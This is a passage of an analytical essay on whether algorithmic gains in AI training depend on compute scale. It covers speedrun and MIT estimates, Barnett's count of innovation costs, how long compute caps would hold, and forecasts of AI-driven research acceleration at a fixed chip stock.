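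The same essay gives 1.58× a year for the MIT estimate at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the total gain was 155-fold. Its author, Hans Gundlach, calls the match suspiciously close. It is probably a coincidence, because most of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, which GPT-2 already used.

If we also count better data and better use of it, the gain since GPT-2 rises from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or 2.2× a year. The gain from data is much less certain. OpenAI apparently trained GPT-2 by repeating a small dataset many times. A 2024 replication of its smallest version matched its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, with fewer than 10 billion tokens of newer text, most of them used only once. Gundlach thinks better text at a fixed data size accounts for a gain of only two to four times, and using the data better accounts for the rest.

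| Comparison | Held roughly constant | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) and speedrun records (2026) | Model size, data, target loss | 1.6× |
| The same, counting gains from data | Model size | 2.2× |
| GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) | Training compute | 2–5× |

The speedrun is an imperfect substitute for a plateau. Its contributors use less and less compute to reach the same loss, whereas a developer on a plateau would use the same compute to reach a lower loss. A method whose gain grows with scale therefore looks worse in the speedrun than it would on a plateau. Contributors could also borrow methods such as rotary encoding from researchers with far more compute, which probably explains why the time fell about 15-fold by January 2025 and much more slowly afterwards. Gundlach reports that progress has recently sped up again, but he expects the competition to hit limits eventually.

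The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b better approximates a plateau in compute, since the two models took similar amounts to train. But the newer model's developers could learn from five years of larger models trained by others. If its training text came partly from such models, that source of gains would gradually run out in a plateau, because nobody would be training larger ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5 also outperformed GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that it had probably taken less training compute. Mowshowitz notes that, judging by the newly published losses, OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-5 therefore probably had a worse base model than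 GPT-4.5 and made up for it in later training.

These losses are uncertain. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and admits that the test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Even if the curve is right, a company can start reasoning training only once. It can improve the training afterwards, but it shouldn't expect the same jump again at fixed compute.

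A comparison between two companies' models is even harder to turn into a yearly rate. In the notes to the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho points out that GPT-5 came out one month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. More likely, OpenAI already had more efficient methods than xAI, or the benchmarks don't capture some of Grok 4's strengths.

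Recent evidence from inside a company bears on the question less directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an 11-week review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. If scale-dependent gains dominated, we would expect progress to follow the growth of compute, but by METR's account it sped up more than compute growth can explain. Training compute was still growing, however, so the result doesn't show how fast progress would be if that growth stopped.

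The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4× when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, relays the sceptics' view that Anthropic's gains seem to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capabilities. Both this view and METR's finding could be true, because spending on compute also pays for experiments and for serving customers.

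If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 a year, then effective compute would grow a quarter as fast, on a logarithmic scale, once training compute stopped growing. If new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5 a year, it would grow about half as fast. Both figures assume that researchers would keep finding methods at the same rate.

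### Which methods can researchers find at a given scale?

The simplest model of research treats all possible methods as a single pool from which researchers draw. In this model, the size of training runs affects neither how many methods are left nor how much compute each would save. A method that would cut compute by a factor of 3 if researchers found it today would cut it by the same factor if they found it in two years.

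Forethought proposes a different model for scale-dependent gains, in which each level of compute has its own pool of methods. A pool becomes available when training runs are large enough for its methods to show an advantage, and researchers explore it further as more of them can afford runs of that size. A discovery can be more valuable if it comes later. For example, a method that would save a factor of 3 today might save a factor of 100 if found years later and used in far larger runs.

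Larger experiments also make a good method easier to recognise. Suppose a method's lead over current practice is 1.1× in small runs and 4× in large ones. Noise or a baseline that researchers have tuned for years could easily hide the lead in the small runs, but even a poor implementation of the method should win in the large ones. Forethought adds that a badly built transformer today might be only 100 times better than an LSTM rather than 1,000 times, and researchers would still notice the advantage.

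Small experiments can mislead researchers about which ideas will work at larger scale. The Epoch AI essay cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The essay also suggests that training on human ratings and on reasoning problems would probably have been a waste of time with models as small as GPT-2, although both became important later. Someone could have had either idea early, but researchers needed larger models to see that it worked.

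The pool model can lower or raise a forecast of progress during a compute plateau. It lowers the forecast because some past discoveries must have come from newly opened pools, and a plateau opens no new ones. Historical progress at fixed compute has also been slower than the headline figure, with a doubling about every 13 months at 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of every 7 or 8.

On the other hand, if each level of compute has its own pool of methods, past discoveries at 10¹⁸ FLOP are a poor guide to how many methods remain at 10²⁶. Forethought thinks larger scales may offer more, and a plateau at 10³² FLOP would give researchers access to pools that are closed at 10²⁷. The essay compares this to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many calculations that no other primate's can. This is a weak reason to expect more methods, because the analogy is about what a larger system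 can do, not how many ways there are to train it. If the past is a poor guide, forecasts should cover a wider range, but that alone doesn't justify higher ones.

A better reason to expect progress to continue for a while is that researchers have explored the largest scale least, because only a few companies can afford runs of that size. If compute stopped growing, those companies could keep looking for improvements there, and falling hardware prices would let others join them. The speedrun shows that exploring one scale can take a long time. GPT-2's smallest version was far below the largest runs by 2020, and six years later contributors were still finding savings at that size. But they had help from ideas and tools developed at larger scales, which would be harder to get if compute stopped growing everywhere.

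Anson Ho doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, and asks why researchers haven't found them already if they are. One answer is that researchers had less reason to look. When compute budgets quadruple every year, a company gains most from methods that suit next year's budget, and it may pass over a method that gives a permanent 20% saving at the current one. If budgets stopped growing, researchers would have to look for such savings, but it is unknown how much they would find because the field has never had to try.

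### Total compute and the largest run

A company's largest training run can keep growing after its total compute stops growing, because the company can change how it divides compute between experiments, final training runs and serving customers. Suppose a final run uses 10% of a company's yearly compute when the total stops growing. The company could still raise that share to 50%, which would allow about 14 more months of growth at the historical pace of 4.1× a year. In that time, the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM would rise by another 70%, and mixture of experts would gain a little too.

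Compute for everything else would shrink from 90% of the total to 50%. If researchers find new methods mainly through experiments, a company that takes compute from experiments for a larger training run would get more out of its existing methods but find fewer new ones. If it took the compute from customers instead, it would lose revenue.

If the largest run stops growing while total compute keeps rising, scale-dependent multipliers stay fixed, but researchers can run more experiments at every size up to the limit. Under Forethought's model, they would explore the already open pools faster but open no new ones.

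A company with a fixed number of chips can also perform more FLOP by keeping them busier, up to the chips' full speed. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that savings of this kind, which reduce cost without reducing FLOP, came to a factor of about 2.25 between 2019 and 2024. In the speedrun since then, they came to only 1.1×, probably because the starting program was already well optimised.

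Total compute shows no sign of a plateau in late 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives Epoch AI's estimates for all AI chips sold so far. Their combined peak speed grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Their capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI expects that capacity to grow more slowly, partly because the next generation of chips is a smaller improvement than the last.

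The total computing power sold would keep growing for a while even if chip sales stayed flat. If the total rises 2.6-fold in a year, about 60% of all the computing power sold so far was sold in that year. If companies bought the same amount in each of the next two years, the total would grow by about 60% in the first and 40% in the second.

The evidence from the largest training runs is less clear. Ho wrote in his 2026 essay that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and OpenAI's base models changed little until GPT-5.2. Their loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, but we can't tell from the published figures whether larger runs or better methods are responsible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign that compute, data or a lack of new algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next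 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion, however, and had changed its mind several times during the review.

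## What follows for compute caps and for AI that automates its own research?

A government that limits the size of training runs needs to know how fast better algorithms will let developers do more within the limit. Anyone forecasting what happens when AI systems take over AI research needs to know how fast algorithms can improve while the stock of chips hardly changes. Scale dependence is a reason to expect slower progress in both cases, so a cap will probably stay effective for longer than the usual trend implies, and a runaway acceleration is less likely. But the strongest version of the argument, that nobody can discover the important methods without very large runs, fits the historical record poorly.

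### Can researchers find these methods without large runs?

If a method shows its advantage only at a large scale, a researcher with a small budget has no reason to keep it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. Josephson argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so limits on hardware would slow the discovery of such advances. He credits compute-dependent methods with perhaps 99% of the total gain so far, but his own group's estimates imply a share of 86% to 89% on a log scale. The estimated gains multiply to a factor of between 670 and 3,850 for the compute-dependent methods (the transformer, sparse attention and mixture of experts) and 2.8 for the others (rotary encoding and layer normalisation).

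A gain that grows with scale can still be easy to see in a small run. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) adds up the training compute of every model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, including the ablations, and gets 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, all on one machine with eight chips. According to the MIT fits, the transformer's lead over the LSTM was already about 175-fold for the largest of those models. Sanderson and colleagues also accept that researchers may often identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments. They use "compute-dependent" to describe the scale at which a method's main benefit appears, which need not be the scale at which it was discovered.

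According to Josephson, Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs are now truly at the frontier. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed, since leading companies now run their small experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. A hundred H100s running for a month at 40% of full speed perform about 10²³ FLOP, a million times more than the largest runs in the MIT scaling experiments.

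Most of Davidson's point still holds under this reply. If experiments of 10²³ FLOP are enough to find methods for runs of 10²⁶, each attempt takes a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. Suppose a method saves a factor of 1.5 at 10²⁶ FLOP and its multiplier grows as C^0.1, about as fast as that of mixture of experts. Its multiplier is then 0.75 at 10²³ FLOP and 0.47 at 10²¹, so it looks harmful in both tests. With a scaling exponent of 0.093, however, its reducible loss is 7% worse than the old method's in the smaller test and 3% worse in the larger one. A researcher who trains at both sizes will see the gap closing and can guess that the method will help at larger scales, while one who trains at a single size will drop it. Tuning errors of one or two per cent could still hide the trend, so extrapolation is easier for a company that can afford many careful mid-sized runs.

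### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the only systematic count of how much compute such discoveries took. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in each original paper and the speed of the hardware used. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they do the same calculation faster and so need no full training run to validate. Among the rest, development compute grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year while computing power per dollar improved 1.3-fold, so cheaper chips account for only part of the growth.

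Barnett also found that a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states. The following counts are based on his list.

| Cap on a project's total operations (FLOP) | Innovations that fit | Examples that this cap newly admits |
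|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 18 | Transformer, AdamW, rotary encoding, SwiGLU, RMSNorm |
| 10²² | 24 | Grouped-query attention, removing duplicate lines from web text |
| 10²³ | 29 | Llama 3's scaling laws, splitting a model's layers across chips |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | Chinchilla scaling, DeepSeekMoE, training last on high-quality text |

The count weights all innovations equally, although their gains differ. Of the 18 under the lowest cap, 11 leave the mathematics of the model unchanged and make the hardware work faster or with less memory, so their compute multiplier is about 1. The other seven include the transformer and most of the refinements that the MIT group tested. Of the components in the MIT total for 2023, the transformer (a 352-fold gain) and the refinements (1.3-fold) fit under the cap, while Chinchilla scaling and mixture of experts do not. On a log scale, the methods that fit account for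 75% of that total, or about 65% if mixture of experts is worth 7× and not 2×, which is more than the half of the count that falls under the cap.

All seven date from 2021 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what a cap would do now. The list's eight innovations from 2024 all took more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven took more than 6×10²² FLOP. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation with non-negligible compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. He accepts that caps at those levels may slow progress.

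Algorithmic ideas may be taking more compute to develop because those that needed little have run out. Researchers with more compute may equally be using more of it on the same kind of idea, and there is some evidence for this. Barnett's figure for Chinchilla scaling is 1.05×10²³ FLOP, but Porian and colleagues, who knew what to look for, recovered the same rule with 3.5×10²⁰. The Warsaw group measured the gain from mixture of experts in runs that probably did not exceed 10²⁰ FLOP. Barnett expects that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop failing runs earlier and turn to ideas that suit small systems.

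Other errors go the opposite way, because his figures leave out failed and unpublished experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and most later tests at scale. They also leave out everything after pretraining and all closed models, whose developers work at the largest scales. The result for eight H100s is weaker still, because only 23 of the 36 innovations have a hardware figure. The 13 without one include six of the seven projects that used the most compute, among them Chinchilla scaling and DeepSeekMoE.

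A limit on chips without a time limit is also much looser than a limit on operations. Eight H100s at 40% of full speed perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, which on paper is enough for 29 of the 36 projects. Eight chips are not enough to test methods for coordinating thousands of chips, but a developer confined to eight would have little use for those methods. Several of them took hardware equivalent to 50 H100s or more.

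### How long would a cap on training runs hold?

A cap on the size of single runs works differently, mainly by keeping developers from using research results at scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal that Forethought discusses, recommends a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP. None of Barnett's 36 projects used that much even in total, so this cap would have blocked none of the original research.

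The proposal also assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run capped at 10²⁴ FLOP would, in a little over four years, match a current run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about the size of the largest today. The proposal therefore adds a ban on some algorithmic research, which it calls "controversial and normally a bad idea". Forethought objects that the threefold trend includes gains that came from growing compute. Developers held at 10²⁴ FLOP would not get those gains, so the cap would limit capabilities for longer and the case for banning research would be weaker.

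How much longer depends on which measurement of progress at fixed compute one believes:

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Basis | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does what 10²⁶ does today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trend that the proposal cites | 4.2 |
| 2–5 | GPT-3 against gpt-oss-20b, by benchmark score | 2.9–6.6 |
| 1.9 | MIT estimate at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2017–2025 | 7.3 |
| 1.6 | NanoGPT speedrun against GPT-2 | 9.7 |
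| 1.13 | The MIT estimate without the transformer | 39 |

The estimate in the last row is almost certainly too slow, since the MIT list of refinements is short and leaves out better data and reinforcement learning. The 1.9 is too fast because it includes the gain from adopting the transformer, which developers cannot repeat. For loss, the speedrun's figure is probably the best guide. It implies that the cap would last more than twice as long as the proposal assumes, which supports Forethought.

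Regulators care about what models can do, however, and the only row based on benchmark scores includes the original threefold rate. That rate may be too high, since gpt-oss-20b's developers could learn from much larger models. But under a cap on new runs, developers could still train on the output of existing larger models. The claim that a cap lasts longer is therefore well supported for loss but uncertain for capabilities.

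Sanderson and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson for policy. They argue that models would still improve if compute stopped growing tomorrow, so hardware controls are not enough and oversight must extend to algorithmic research. Their main evidence is the combined 3.5× gain in small models, along with DeepSeek-V3, which Chinese developers trained under export controls. The 3.5× gain comes from methods that every large developer already uses, so it can't show how fast new ones would arrive. DeepSeek-V3's reported chip-hours imply a few times 10²⁴ FLOP, so it doesn't show what developers could do under a cap of 10²⁴. Sanderson and colleagues themselves quote the head of DeepSeek as saying that the company's problem was the ban on chip shipments, not money.

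The two positions are compatible, since a cap can last longer than expected and still be gradually undermined by algorithmic gains. Josephson, a member of the same group as Sanderson, argues both that controls will slow the discovery and testing of the largest advances and that gains that don't need scale will keep accruing below whatever threshold a regulator picks. Whether those gains justify restricting research depends on whether they take four years or ten to undo the cap, and the present evidence can't rule out either.

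### Restraining algorithms while compute grows

Some proposals would instead slow algorithmic progress while letting compute grow. According to Forethought, the *AI 2040* plan would do this while raising the largest runs from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. Forethought thinks scale dependence makes this hard, because larger runs make good methods more obvious and may open up new ones.

The size of the problem depends on how fast a method's advantage grows with compute (C). Suppose researchers have overlooked a method, or agreed not to pursue it, when its multiplier is only 1.1× at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the multiplier grows as C^0.33, as the transformer's does against the LSTM in the MIT fits, it reaches about 100× at 10³² FLOP. Anyone running experiments at that scale would notice the gain, even with a clumsy implementation. If the multiplier grows as C^0.1, it reaches 4.4×, which would still be hard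 to miss and worth a great deal of money.

Defenders of such plans could reply that a regulator can stop developers from using a method even after they have found it. Very few organisations could train with 10³⁰ FLOP, so inspectors inside them could check which methods they use, whereas thousands of researchers could use methods that work at 10²¹ FLOP. But the plans would then depend on enforcing a ban rather than slowing discovery, and the developers would know exactly how much they were giving up by complying.

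### When AI systems do the research

Software-only acceleration is the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress feeds on itself while hardware stays almost fixed. Whether that happens depends, in many models, on a number called r, which measures how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Davidson gives the usual estimate:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)/(growth rate of research input)

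In a simple version of the model, algorithmic efficiency S is proportional to R^r, where R is all the research done so far. While research input grows at a steady rate, R grows at that same rate and S grows r times as fast, so the ratio of their growth rates gives r. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the research those chips can do, so the research added to R each year is proportional to S. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore slows if r is below 1, but if r is above 1 it accelerates until something else stops it.

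Davidson's made-up figures for mixture of experts show how scale dependence can mislead here. Suppose a company's research input quadruples over some period. It finds methods that together save a factor of 2 at any scale. It also finds mixture of experts, which is worth 1.1× at the scale of its discovery and 4× after the company has multiplied its training compute by 1,000. The company measures a total gain of 2 × 4 = 8, so

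r = ln 8/ln 4 = 1.5

At fixed compute the same discoveries would have given only 2 × 1.1 = 2.2, so

r = ln 2.2/ln 4 = 0.57

If the first doubling takes six months, the first estimate implies that the next two would take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and that infinitely many doublings would finish within about two and a half years. The second estimate implies that the next three would take 10, 17 and 29 months. The research and discoveries are the same in both cases, and only the compute at which the company measured them differs.

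Realistic corrections are probably smaller. In Davidson's example of year-by-year comparison, correcting the gain from 3.3× to 2.5× lowers r by 24%. The correction is larger for estimates that compare with an old method over many years. Forethought's figures from the MIT work, a doubling every 13 months instead of every 7, cut r roughly in half.

| r as measured | r after the small correction | r after the large correction |
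|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| 2.5 | 1.90 | 1.26 |

Davidson concludes that scale dependence is probably not a significant drag on an intelligence explosion. That is fair if r is well above 1, but the small correction pushes any measured value between 1 and 1.31 below the threshold. With r at 0.91, each doubling takes only 7% longer than the last, so the first few doublings would be hard to tell from an explosion. The large correction pushes any measured value up to about 2 below the threshold. Forecasters who take r from published estimates of algorithmic progress over the last decade should use the large correction, and perhaps a larger one, because even the 13-month figure includes the one-time switch to the transformer.

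Scale dependence can also keep the threshold for r high. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, uses a simple model in which research output is proportional to the square root of labour and the square root of experiment compute. With experiment compute fixed, 100 times more AI labour then gives only 10 times more research, and the threshold for r rises from 1 to 2. Better algorithms can lower it again by reducing the compute each experiment needs. But an experiment that needs 10²⁵ FLOP because the gain it tests for can't be detected with less will still need that much after algorithms improve. If most remaining gains were of that kind, automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. The transformer's history and Barnett's list suggest that most are not, but both cover only past gains.

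Some forecasters think the self-improvement loop is far too weak to sustain itself even before correcting for scale dependence, which lowers the estimate of its strength further. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where models succeeded without human help on only 86% of those that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

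### Faster progress at Anthropic, with compute still growing

The best evidence against Naam's view came two months later, from METR's review of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the review's central measurement, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, tentatively about 80% according to Lorica. Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. These staff estimates come from interviews and informal polls, so they are weak evidence on their own.

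Cotra, who did not work on the review, calculates how much faster algorithms must improve for the growth of capability to double. She treats capability as effective compute. If training compute and better methods each contributed 1 unit of yearly growth on a log scale, the total was 2. Doubling it to 4 while compute still contributes 1 requires methods to contribute 3, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the earlier growth, the factor would be 2.5. Under her square-root model, labour must increase by roughly the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times allowing for uncertainty, and perhaps 10 times by now because the easiest improvements are found first.

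Even if METR is right that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, progress may still depend on compute growing. In the example, if training compute stopped growing, its contribution of 1 would vanish at once. The remaining 3 was also measured while runs were getting larger. If scale dependence accounts for the same share of it as in the two corrections above, 2.3 would remain after the small correction and 1.5 after the large one. The total before the acceleration was 2, so the same result is compatible with fixed-compute progress slightly faster than Anthropic's old pace or a quarter slower.

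A real plateau in compute would also limit the chips available for running experiments and AI assistants, which these figures don't account for. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was judging a company that expects to keep adding chips.

Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation from the finding reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its successors without human help. Both could be right about Anthropic while its compute is growing, but neither extrapolation is evidence that r exceeds 1 on a fixed stock of chips. Cotra also warns that once the easy improvements are gone, the speed-up in labour has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace.

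Anthropic may already have the figures needed to tell the two cases apart. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw the company's historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and on its training compute in each domain. Those details are not public. METR reports that Anthropic made redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.
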